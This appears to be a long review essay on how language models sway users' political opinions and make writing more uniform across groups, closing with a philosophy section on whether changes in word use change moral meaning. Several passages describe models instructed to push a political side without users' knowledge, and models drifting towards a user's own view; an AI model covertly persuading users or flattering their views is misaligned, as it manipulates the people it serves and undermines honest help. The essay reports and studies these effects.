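Demand effects, in which people guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, probably explain little of the shift in opinions. Only about 14% of the people in the 2023 study guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and the 2026 study hid its main question among others. The shift also stayed the same size when people were told that the assistant was biased, even though that warning gave anyone trying to give the "right" answer a reason to move away from the assistant's position.

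The samples are a more serious limitation. Jakesch and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. Six in ten participants leaned liberal, and more than half had a degree. Random assignment means the assistant did cause the shift in these people, but paid participants have little at stake. Someone writing to her representative about fracking has probably thought about the issue more and might resist the suggestions, or she might accept more of them if she is in a hurry.

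In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even committed partisans changed their choices after talking to a chatbot with opposing politics. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

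GPT-4 also sorted the chatbots' arguments in the transcripts by rhetorical technique, such as appeals to authority, and by framing. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots showed no statistically significant difference in technique, but the conservative one framed the budget more in terms of security and the liberal one more in terms of fairness and equality. Each chatbot also recommended different spending, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the recommendation. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot directly for its opinion.

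The biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary use is that the researchers told the models which side to take. A company or government could do the same, so the experiments are a realistic test of deliberate persuasion, in which someone sets a model up to push a view. The user doesn't have to know about it, and in all of these experiments people thought they were getting help or information. To study incidental influence, where any push comes from tendencies the model acquired in training, researchers have to use models that nobody has told to take a side.

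### Which way do models lean by default?

Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 language models questions that political scientists had put to 60,000 American voters, on topics such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Every model whose answers they could place on the voters' scale fell on the Democratic side, and some gave more liberal answers than the average strong Democrat. But when the researchers asked the models to vote on real bills as members of Congress, most landed between the two parties.

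A model's political leaning can vary by topic, which the averages don't show. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. It could therefore push the same person towards liberal views on some issues and conservative views on others.

Much of the lean seems to come from the later stages of training. The researchers compared three models before and after developers turned them into chatbots, a process that includes preference tuning. On a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, two of the models started near the centre and one was already somewhat liberal. Afterwards, all three scored close to −2.75. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to vote in the 2024 US presidential election. The untuned version of Mistral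 AI's Mixtral chose Joe Biden 47 times out of 100, and the tuned version chose him every time. Neither study separated the effect of preference tuning from that of the other steps in making a chatbot, so raters' preferences may not be the whole cause.

Asking a model to choose between "support" and "oppose" can make it look more partisan than it is in use, because people rarely ask it for such a choice. To get closer to real conversations, Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other models then judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral.

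| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

All the models lean liberal, but most of their answers take no side. The judges often disagreed (average Cohen's kappa was 0.38), which makes small differences between the models unreliable.

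### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Potter and colleagues tested whether these leanings affect people. In 2024, before Biden withdrew from the election, they had 695 registered voters exchange five messages about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. Before and after, everyone divided 100 points between the candidates to show how far they leaned towards each.

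On average, people who talked to a model gave Biden 50.8 points before the conversation and 52.4 after it. Compared with the control group, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The paper's headline figure is larger: Biden's lead rose from 0.7% to 4.6%. This is because the paper counts anyone who gives Biden more than 50 points as a whole vote for him, so a voter who moves from 50 to 51 adds a full vote to the lead but barely changes the average. About a quarter of the voters who started at exactly 50 moved to Biden's side, which accounts for much of the change.

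The models favoured Biden in these conversations, but this may not be why people moved. The control group received no new information, so the experiment compares talking to a somewhat biased source with talking to nobody. Llama was the most favourable to Biden and GPT-4 the least, yet GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect. The three estimates are too close to rank confidently, however. Among voters who started neutral, those who received more pro-Biden answers moved further towards him. But a model's answers depend partly on what the person says, so someone already warming to Biden might have prompted more praise for him.

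In another of Fisher and colleagues' tasks, people used a chatbot to learn about obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act, an American wildlife protection law from 1900. On topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards support, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. The neutral chatbot may have had a hidden liberal lean. It may also be that a plain description of a law that protects wildlife is enough to make most people like it, since more than 80% of people began by asking what the topic was. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

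Aldahoul and colleagues ran the best test so far. Each of their 1,523 participants considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On most topics, they talked to a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported or opposed the proposal. For each topic, the researchers picked the models with the most liberal and the most conservative leanings they had measured. They told the model either to argue for its side or only to stay on the topic. In two other conditions, people talked to a model that presented both sides, or they had no conversation.

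The table shows how each kind of model changed the odds of choosing the conservative side, compared with those last two conditions combined. A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the odds doubled.

| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning, told to argue | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Liberal-leaning, told to argue | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Conservative-leaning, left alone | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
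| Liberal-leaning, left alone | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |

Models instructed to argue shifted people's views in both directions, but the same kinds of models had no effect without those instructions. The difference between the two conditions was 10.6 percentage points.

The paper's abstract also reports that talking to a model moved people by 3.5 points on average, more than a typical campaign advertisement. That average includes both conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue and conversations in which they hadn't. It would have been higher if they had told more of the models to argue, and about zero if they had told none, so it doesn't measure the effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about taxes.

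The experiment could have missed a small effect. If we convert odds to percentage points at the same rate as the paper's other results, the interval for models left alone allows for a shift of up to about one and a half points towards the model's side. People could also answer only "support" or "oppose", so the experiment would not have recorded someone becoming slightly less sure of her position. Potter and colleagues used a 100-point scale, which could detect such small changes, and found an increase of about two points. The results are therefore compatible if a single conversation has a real but very small incidental influence. The models and questions also differed, since Potter and colleagues used models from 2024 and asked about two famous candidates.

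Perhaps models that aren't told to take a side persuade so little because they seldom argue for one. Most of their answers to real political questions were neutral, and a lean that shows up when a model is forced to choose a side may hardly appear in a three-minute chat. Models may also drift towards the user's own view, as GPT-3 kept doing in the 2023 writing experiment until the researchers added further instructions.

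These were all conversations, though, and a writing assistant that hasn't been told to take a side might have a different effect. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, essays by people who relied heavily on a chatbot were more often neutral. If an ordinary assistant changes its users' opinions at all, it might make them less committed instead of moving them to the left or right. An experiment that measures only movement towards one side would miss this.

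The evidence on who resists persuasion is also mixed. Fisher and colleagues found that people's opinions shifted toward the chatbot's even when it argued against their own party. Aldahoul and colleagues expected the same result, but people in their experiment shifted less when the chatbot argued against their party. In Potter and colleagues' study, some Trump supporters became firmer in their support after talking to a model they considered left-wing.

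### How long does a shift last?

All of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the writing or conversation. The second 2026 experiment had a baseline from weeks earlier but no later follow-up. Jakesch and colleagues guessed that the shift in their study was probably temporary. Research on campaign advertising gives some reason to agree, since Aldahoul and colleagues note that the effects of a single advertisement usually fade within days or weeks.

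Deliberate persuasion by a chatbot can last longer. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. That chatbot's task was to argue against beliefs about past events, and facts that undermined those beliefs would still do so two months later. A preference that someone picked up while accepting autocomplete suggestions may have fewer reasons to sustain it.

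Repeated use could make up for fading. Suppose, as an invented example, that each weekly conversation moves a person two points towards a model's view and that half of any shift fades before the next one. A week after the first conversation, she is one point from where she started, and the second conversation takes her to three. The third takes her to three and a half, and later ones bring her closer to four but never past it. So regular use can maintain a small shift indefinitely, but the shift grows without limit only if there is no fading. If only a tenth faded each week, the limit would be 20 points, so the rate of fading matters as much as the size of the first shift.

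The example assumes that she keeps using the model. In Potter and colleagues' study, of the 58 Trump supporters whose support fell after talking to a model, only two became less favourable towards AI, whereas 32 of those whose support held or grew did. People who dislike a model's answers may use it less or switch to another, so those who keep using it would tend to be the ones it can influence.

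Naaman worries about elections, and told Science News that to flip one "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A model with hundreds of millions of users could sway that many people by persuading only a small fraction of them. But the shift would have to last until polling day, affect how people vote as well as what they think about an issue, and not be cancelled out by other models, advertisements and friends pushing the other way. Researchers can't learn whether this happens from a survey taken a few minutes after someone writes an essay. They would have to contact the same people again weeks later and record which models they had used in the meantime.

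## Do people who use language models write more alike?

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across a group. A writing assistant could cause it without changing the group's average. If one person's support for a policy is 20 out of 100 and another's is 80, and both move to 50 after using the same assistant, the average is still 50 but they no longer disagree. Detecting homogenization requires comparing texts across the group, because one text, even a bland one, can't show that variety has fallen.

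Texts can become more alike even while each one gets better. Suppose three parents write to the school about its rule on sending pupils home, and each letter gives four reasons. The first letter shares one reason with the second and a different one with the third, while the second and third share none. If the similarity of two letters is the fraction of their reasons they share, the three pairs score 0.25, 0.25 and 0, an average of 0.17.

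Now suppose all three use an assistant, and each includes the two reasons it suggests, lost learning time and pupils' wellbeing. The first two letters also share one other reason, so the pairs now score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.58. A panel that rated the original letters 5, 6 and 4 out of 10 rates the new ones 7, 7 and 6. Every letter is better, but the head teacher reads seven different reasons instead of ten.

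Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, use the same idea for real essays. They define the homogenization of an essay as its average similarity to the others on its topic. With *n* essays on the topic,

homogenization of essay *d* = (sum of the similarities between *d* and each other essay) / (*n* − 1)

and the average over all essays is the score for the group. A program can calculate similarity from shared wording or from embeddings.

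This score rises only if the texts move closer together. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit essays about self-driving cars, the essays mostly moved in the same direction on the map. But if they had all moved in the same direction and by the same distance, they would have stayed as far apart as before.

### Better stories, but less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people with access asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had access to AI.

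Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points in the one-idea group and 0.72 in the five-idea group. The scores of the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. This comparison is rough, because the two most extreme stories determine the range. The embeddings also don't show whether a reader would notice the increase.

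The writers who used GPT-4 probably wrote more alike because they stayed close to the ideas it gave them. Their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unassisted stories were to randomly chosen ideas on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories.

### A tuned model and an untuned one

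In Padmakumar and He's experiment, 38 experienced writers produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could press tab to see five possible continuations. Writers accepted one about 70% of the time they requested suggestions, and about a third of the text in the essays written with each model came from that model.

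| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. But GPT-3 falls between the other two in every row, so it may have had a small effect that 100 essays per group were too few to detect.

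InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's. The five continuations it offered at a time had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. Its phrases also repeated across essays. "Selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the essays people wrote with InstructGPT, while no five-word phrase appeared more than seven times in the essays people wrote alone.

The keystroke records show which words people typed and which came from the model. The phrases that people typed themselves were about as varied with either model as without one. The loss of variety in the essays came from the text that InstructGPT contributed, so the experiment found no sign that the writers themselves had changed. It couldn't have detected a slow change, because each essay took about 15 minutes.

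### Indian and American writers

If writers converge, it also matters whose style they converge on. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who would get autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. They gave the model the topic but didn't tell it to favour any culture.

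The first food the language model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The model usually adapted once a writer had typed enough to show an Indian context.

Without suggestions, Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48. When both groups had the assistant, the average was 0.54, an increase of a little under half a standard deviation. The reported *p*-value is tiny, but it overstates the certainty because the test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations when they all come from the same 118 people.

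Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other to find out which group's writing had shifted. The assistant brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, but brought American writing only 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing.

One reason may be that the Indian writers used more of the model's suggestions, which made up 53% of their text, compared with 42% for the Americans. The suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. So some of the convergence was probably towards stock phrases that both groups accepted from GPT-4o, rather than towards the way Americans write without help.

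A second test supports the main finding. The researchers trained a program to tell from a text whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Of the 65 people with an assistant, 36 were Indian, so a program that always answered "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The exact figures are unreliable because there were few emails to train on, but the difference between the two countries had almost disappeared in the assisted emails. The emails had no reason to mention festivals or favourite dishes, so the convergence can't be only a change in which things people named.

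Better grammar doesn't explain it either. According to an automatic checker, the assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries, and the reduction in the Indian texts was small enough to be due to chance.

The assistant also made the Indian writers' vocabulary more varied. Without it, their texts had a lower share of different words than the Americans' texts did, and with it, the gap closed. Each Indian text became more varied while the texts as a whole became more alike, which is possible because a text can use many different words and still share them with other texts.

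### What happened to Diwali

Agarwal and colleagues also read the texts to see how the descriptions had changed. One person writing without the assistant described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi with the family, light earthen lamps and worship cows. A text written with the assistant mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", new clothes and gifts. These details are accurate, but much of the description would also fit Christmas.

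One person writing without a language model about biryani, a rice dish, described making it in the Malabar style with nutmeg, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The text written with a model's help mentioned "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice. The researchers argue that such words present the dish as exotic, from the viewpoint of someone who didn't grow up with it.

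These examples show what kind of detail can disappear, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and don't report how often this happened. The assisted texts also keep some specifics. The one about Diwali mentions lighting diyas (small oil lamps) and setting off fireworks, and the one about biryani names the Hyderabadi version. The two texts in each pair come from different people, so the assisted writer might have given less detail even without help.

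There is less evidence that people changed what they wrote about. Of the Indians, 3 of the 24 without the assistant chose Christmas (12.5%), as did 5 of the 36 with it (13.9%). Sushi appeared in none of the unassisted texts and three of the assisted ones. Among texts about a celebrity, 54% of the unassisted and 44% of the assisted ones were about Indian public figures, a difference of a few people. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small for a firm conclusion. Most writers seem to have kept their own subject and let the model supply part of the description.

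The people with the assistant also finished about a third faster, which helps explain why they accepted so many suggestions. The experiment didn't include a later writing task without the assistant, so we don't know whether they would have kept describing Diwali in the same general terms.

### Reddit, local news and scientific abstracts

These experiments show that shared suggestions can make texts more alike. To see whether this is happening outside experiments, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The texts dated from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the Patch articles, which ended in November 2023. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026).

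The researchers scored every text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of each month's scores. The variance doesn't depend on the average, so it would stay the same if every Reddit user's stories became more complex by the same amount. It would fall if the simpler writers' stories became more complex and the others' didn't change.

| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards |
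|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Falling |
| Computer science abstracts | Already falling | No clear jump | Falling nearly three times as fast |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling, but only just statistically significant |

In their discussion, Sourati and colleagues describe both an immediate shock and a lasting effect, but only Patch had an immediate drop. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few local journalists could have relied on it within weeks of its release. A change in Patch's staff or how it produced articles seems at least as likely a cause.

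The gradual declines on Reddit and in the abstracts are better evidence. The researchers also used a detector to estimate what share of each month's texts a model had written. They then used a Granger test to check whether the share in earlier months improved a forecast of the variance based on past variance alone. The share improved the forecast for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch.

The Reddit result is weaker than its *p*-value of 0.002 suggests. The test used 20 earlier months of both series to predict each month, so it fitted about forty coefficients to some sixty months of data. A model with that many coefficients for so little data can fit noise. Even a perfect Granger test can't rule out a third factor, such as an influx of new contributors who used ChatGPT and also wrote more like one another.

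A controlled test avoids this problem by starting from the same texts each time. Researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most cases, the variance fell by between a fifth and a half, which is consistent with the corpus study. Among the exceptions, the variance rose by nearly a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

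Sourati and colleagues also tested whether texts lose clues about their writers, as well as variety, when language models rewrite them. They trained programs to guess a writer's age, personality, political party and other traits from a text. The programs guessed less accurately on the rewritten texts than on the originals, but still better than chance. They also attributed the rewritten texts more often to older people, Democrats and people with strong moral concerns. The writers took no part in the rewriting, so it can't have changed their own concerns.

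However, the programs were trained only on original texts, so some of their errors may have come from the unfamiliar style. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate program on the assisted texts, and it still did worse, so their result is better evidence that the cues themselves had weakened.

### An opinion article with a similar message

Three of the corpus study's researchers also wrote a broader opinion article that is easy to confuse with it. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that language models are narrowing people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. The article draws together existing results, including the corpus study's, and reports no new data, so the two aren't independent evidence.

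The University of Southern California's news story about it (Grimmett, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*) correctly describes it as an opinion paper, but the picture caption calls it "a new study". The story opens by stating as fact that chatbots are standardizing how people "speak, write and think". The evidence for these three claims is very uneven. Experiments have shown that shared suggestions make texts more alike, whereas the podcast studies found only that some words became more common in speech. As evidence about thought, the article relies partly on experiments in which biased models changed people's opinions. These show that a model can move people towards the opinion it expresses, which would make a group's opinions more alike only if its members used models with similar biases.

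The article is more careful than the news story, acknowledging that some standardization helps people coordinate and can reduce prejudice against nonstandard dialects. A scientist whose first language isn't English may be glad if reviewers can no longer tell that from the writing.

### Why do models give similar answers?

A model picks each word partly at random, so a thousand people who ask it for help with the same letter won't all get the same result. But training makes it favour common patterns, and preference tuning seems to narrow its choices further.

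Suppose an untuned model opens a letter about school discipline in one of seven ways, using one opening 40% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two parents would get the same opening 22% of the time (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²). Now suppose raters slightly prefer the most common opening, and tuning raises its share to 70% and cuts each of the others to 5%. The two parents would then get the same opening about half the time.

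The same process can make models from different developers produce similar text. If a second developer's raters also prefer the familiar opening, a parent who uses that developer's model will match the first parent about half the time too. Shared training text should have a similar effect. But models still differ considerably, as Juzek's comparison of the words they use especially often showed.

The example assumes that raters prefer familiar text, which is plausible. Padmakumar and He's result is consistent with this, since the tuned model gave less varied suggestions than the untuned one. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and tuning could narrow a model's answers even if its raters did not prefer familiar text.

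The narrowing can be extreme when a question seems to have a right answer. Han cites a study by Park and colleagues in which repeated runs of GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same response to psychological survey questions that divided people. Some responses changed sharply when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so a model can give uniform answers without having anything like a settled opinion.

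Language models' essays vary more than their survey answers, but less than people's essays. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which an essay by a person added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote its essays alone. A person who edits a draft or rejects suggestions restores some variety, so the loss should be smaller when people and models write together.

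### Can different prompts keep the variety?

Doshi and Hauser's writers all got their ideas from the same model, prompted in much the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends their experiment by using ten different AI personas to generate 300 story plots. Writers given these plots produced stories about as varied as those by people without AI. When each writer received one plot, there was even some evidence that the stories were more varied. The study concludes that the loss of variety may come from how people deploy a model and not from the model itself.

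This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to make writers more alike. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers planned the variety across the whole group. A person who opens ChatGPT for one story sees only her own suggestions, so she can judge whether they're good but can't tell whether many other people are getting similar ones.

Personas also don't always add variety. In their opinion article, Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which college application essays written entirely by models remained very similar, even when the prompts described different applicants or the researchers made the models' word choices more random. The two findings are compatible because a persona may produce a different starting idea for a person to develop in her own way, while a model that writes the whole essay can return to its usual phrases. Sourati and colleagues also question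 whether variety from personas reflects real differences between people, since models asked to speak as members of a group often fall back on stereotypes.

Another possibility is to adapt the model to each user. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study this with a mathematical model. In its simplest version, every author has a preferred style and uses an assistant whose style never changes. Over time, each author settles at

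(1 − λ) × own preferred style + λ × the assistant's style

where λ measures the pressure to conform and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one author chooses "crucial" over "important" 10% of the time, another does so 50% of the time, and the assistant does so 80% of the time. If λ is one half, the authors end up at 45% and 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If λ is 1, they write identically. If each had an assistant that already matched her own style, neither would move.

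Writers in this model may conform more than is good for the group, because the shared style makes their own text clearer and more acceptable to reviewers, while part of the harm from lost variety falls on other people. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only on simulated writers. Their work explains how convergence could happen and what might prevent it, but it doesn't measure how strong λ is for real writers.

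*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that experiments have so far covered only a few combinations of people, models and tasks. Most found a loss of variety, but most also tested one model with one kind of prompt, the setup in which a loss is most likely.

### When a new word adds variety

The spread of a word that a model uses often can make people's word choices more varied, even though it looks like homogenization. Han distinguishes diffusion, in which a word becomes more common, from convergence, in which people's choices among competing words become less evenly distributed.

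Suppose people in a community say "important" 90% of the time and "crucial" 10% of the time. Two speakers chosen at random will pick the same word 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the share of "crucial" rises to 40%, they will agree only 52% of the time, so their language has become more varied. Agreement returns to 82% only if "crucial" goes on to reach 90%. A study that counted only "crucial" would show a steady rise throughout, so it couldn't be used to determine whether people's language was becoming more varied or more alike.

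Most of the evidence on marker words is limited because the researchers looked for words that had become more common. The two podcast studies also looked at words that ChatGPT tends to edit out or at synonyms of the marker words, and neither found a general decline in these words.

But neither study measured how often speakers chose a marker word, such as "crucial", over its alternatives. To test for convergence in speech, researchers would have to find every point where a speaker could have said "crucial", record which word the speaker chose, and check whether speakers' choices had become more alike.

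## When does a change in word use become a change in moral meaning?

A complete record of when people say "crucial" and when they say "important" wouldn't show what they mean by a moral word. Suppose "harm" appeared 10 times per 10,000 words in a school's newsletters in 2022 and 20 times per 10,000 in 2026. Four different changes could explain the increase.

The school may have had more accidents to report, so only the word's frequency changed. Its associations may also have changed, if it used to appear beside "playground" and "injury" and now appears beside "wellbeing" and "online". Or parents may have a new conception of harm, meaning the beliefs and associations a person has about what a concept covers. A mother who now believes that a public telling-off leaves children anxious for weeks will count it as harm. The word's extension may also have changed. Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of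 "Meaning"* (1975) defines a term's extension as the set of things the term is true of.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a new conception and a new extension, because in both cases people apply the word to things they used to leave out. If "harm" has always covered anything that leaves a child anxious for weeks, the mother has learned a fact about telling-offs, and the word's extension has not changed. The extension has changed only if "harm" is now true of something it used to be false of, such as a telling-off that a child forgets by lunchtime.

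Extensions also have unclear boundaries. Putnam calls it a severe idealization to suppose that there is a definite set of trees, since some plants are borderline cases and it is unclear which plants count as borderline. "Harm" presumably has more borderline cases than "tree" does, so the only change in its extension might be that some of these cases become clear.

### Does usage decide what a word applies to?

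According to use-based theories of meaning, many of them inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, a word's meaning comes from how a community uses it. One person can misuse a word by departing from how everyone else uses it, but it is hard to see how nearly everyone could misuse it for centuries. "Nice" once meant "foolish", and nobody thinks today's speakers are all misusing it.

Even on these theories, not every change in how people apply a word changes its meaning. If a whole town believes a false rumour that a teacher hit a pupil, everyone will call him violent, but the meaning of "violent" will stay the same. The change has to last, spread through the community and remain when people agree on the facts. If parents and teachers at a school all know that a child forgot a telling-off by lunchtime, and they keep calling such telling-offs harm for years, "harm" has a new meaning at that school.

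Externalists disagree, because they think the meaning of some words depends partly on things outside speakers' heads. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its seas and rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before modern chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings about the liquid they each called "water", yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

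If someone had brought a barrel of XYZ to England in 1750, people there would have called it water, but chemists a century later would not have. Putnam denies that the meaning of "water" would have changed in between. The people of 1750 would have been mistaken, although nobody alive then could have corrected them.

Other people also help determine what a speaker's words refer to. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and has the same idea of both. His word "elm" still refers only to elms, because some people in his community can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labor. Similarly, a person can talk about gold without being able to test for it, as long as she can rely on somebody who can.

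Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends this point to words that depend more on convention than on chemistry. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. So he had a false belief about arthritis rather than a private meaning for the word.

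Burge then imagines that the man's life, body and inner experiences are exactly the same, but that physicians, lexicographers and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. In that community the word has a different extension, and the man's statement about his thigh could be true.

Burge's example therefore allows a community to change what a word means, if the people whose usage sets the standard change too. He and a use theorist would probably agree that a word's meaning had changed if doctors and patients all came to apply it more broadly and dictionaries recorded the broader use. They could disagree if millions of patients started calling thigh pain "arthritis" but doctors didn't. The use theorist might say the word had gained a new meaning, at least in everyday speech, while an externalist like Burge could say the patients were making a very common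 mistake.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalism is more popular than internalism, though David Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and others have developed internalist alternatives. Some resist externalism because they think what a person means must ultimately come from her own attitudes and behaviour. Jackman (1996), in *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, notes that many see a conflict between this intuition and the practice of interpreting people in light of their community and surroundings.

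### Is there anything for "wrong" to be right about?

Speakers can misapply "water" because its meaning depends on a chemical structure, and "arthritis" because its meaning depends on how doctors use the word. It is less clear what could play either role for "wrong" or "harm". Moral realists think something does, because they believe there are moral facts largely independent of what people think or agree on. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that moral words get their reference in much the same way as scientific ones.

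Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, set out Boyd's proposal in order to attack it. For Boyd, a word refers to a property if the property "regulates" the word's use, meaning that causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. These connections include reliable ways of recognising easy cases, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts.

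David Brink, another realist, suggested that the use of "good" is regulated by whatever meets human needs and helps people flourish. If so, two people could have very different conceptions of goodness and still share the concept, just as two physicists with rival theories can both be talking about electrons. A community that began to praise something that ruins people's lives would be wrong about what is good, however many people joined in. The extension of "good" would change only if some property other than human flourishing came to regulate how people use the word.

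Horgan and Timmons object with a thought experiment they call Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "right" is consequentialist, so an act is right if it has the best outcome. People on Moral Twin Earth have the same word, but a deontological property regulates its use, so some acts are wrong whatever their outcome. If a doctor could save five patients by deceiving a sixth, people on Earth would call the deception right, and people on Moral Twin Earth would deny that it is right.

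If moral words referred to whatever causally regulates their use, the two groups would be talking about different properties, as with H₂O and XYZ, and both could be correct. This seems wrong. In a similar example with Martians, Horgan and Timmons point out that the two peoples would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. They also give the human example of Putnam, who believed it was morally permissible for governments to spend money on welfare, and his colleague Robert Nozick, who believed it was not. If each man's standards were systematic enough, Boyd's theory might imply that they were not contradicting each other.

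Two papers reply to this influential objection. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to it, because the theory places an epistemic constraint on reference. For a word to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word, and their use must also bear the right relation to knowledge about the property. In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson accepts that the two groups disagree but denies that they must therefore be referring to the same thing. Two people can disagree over what the doctor should do even if each means something different by "right".

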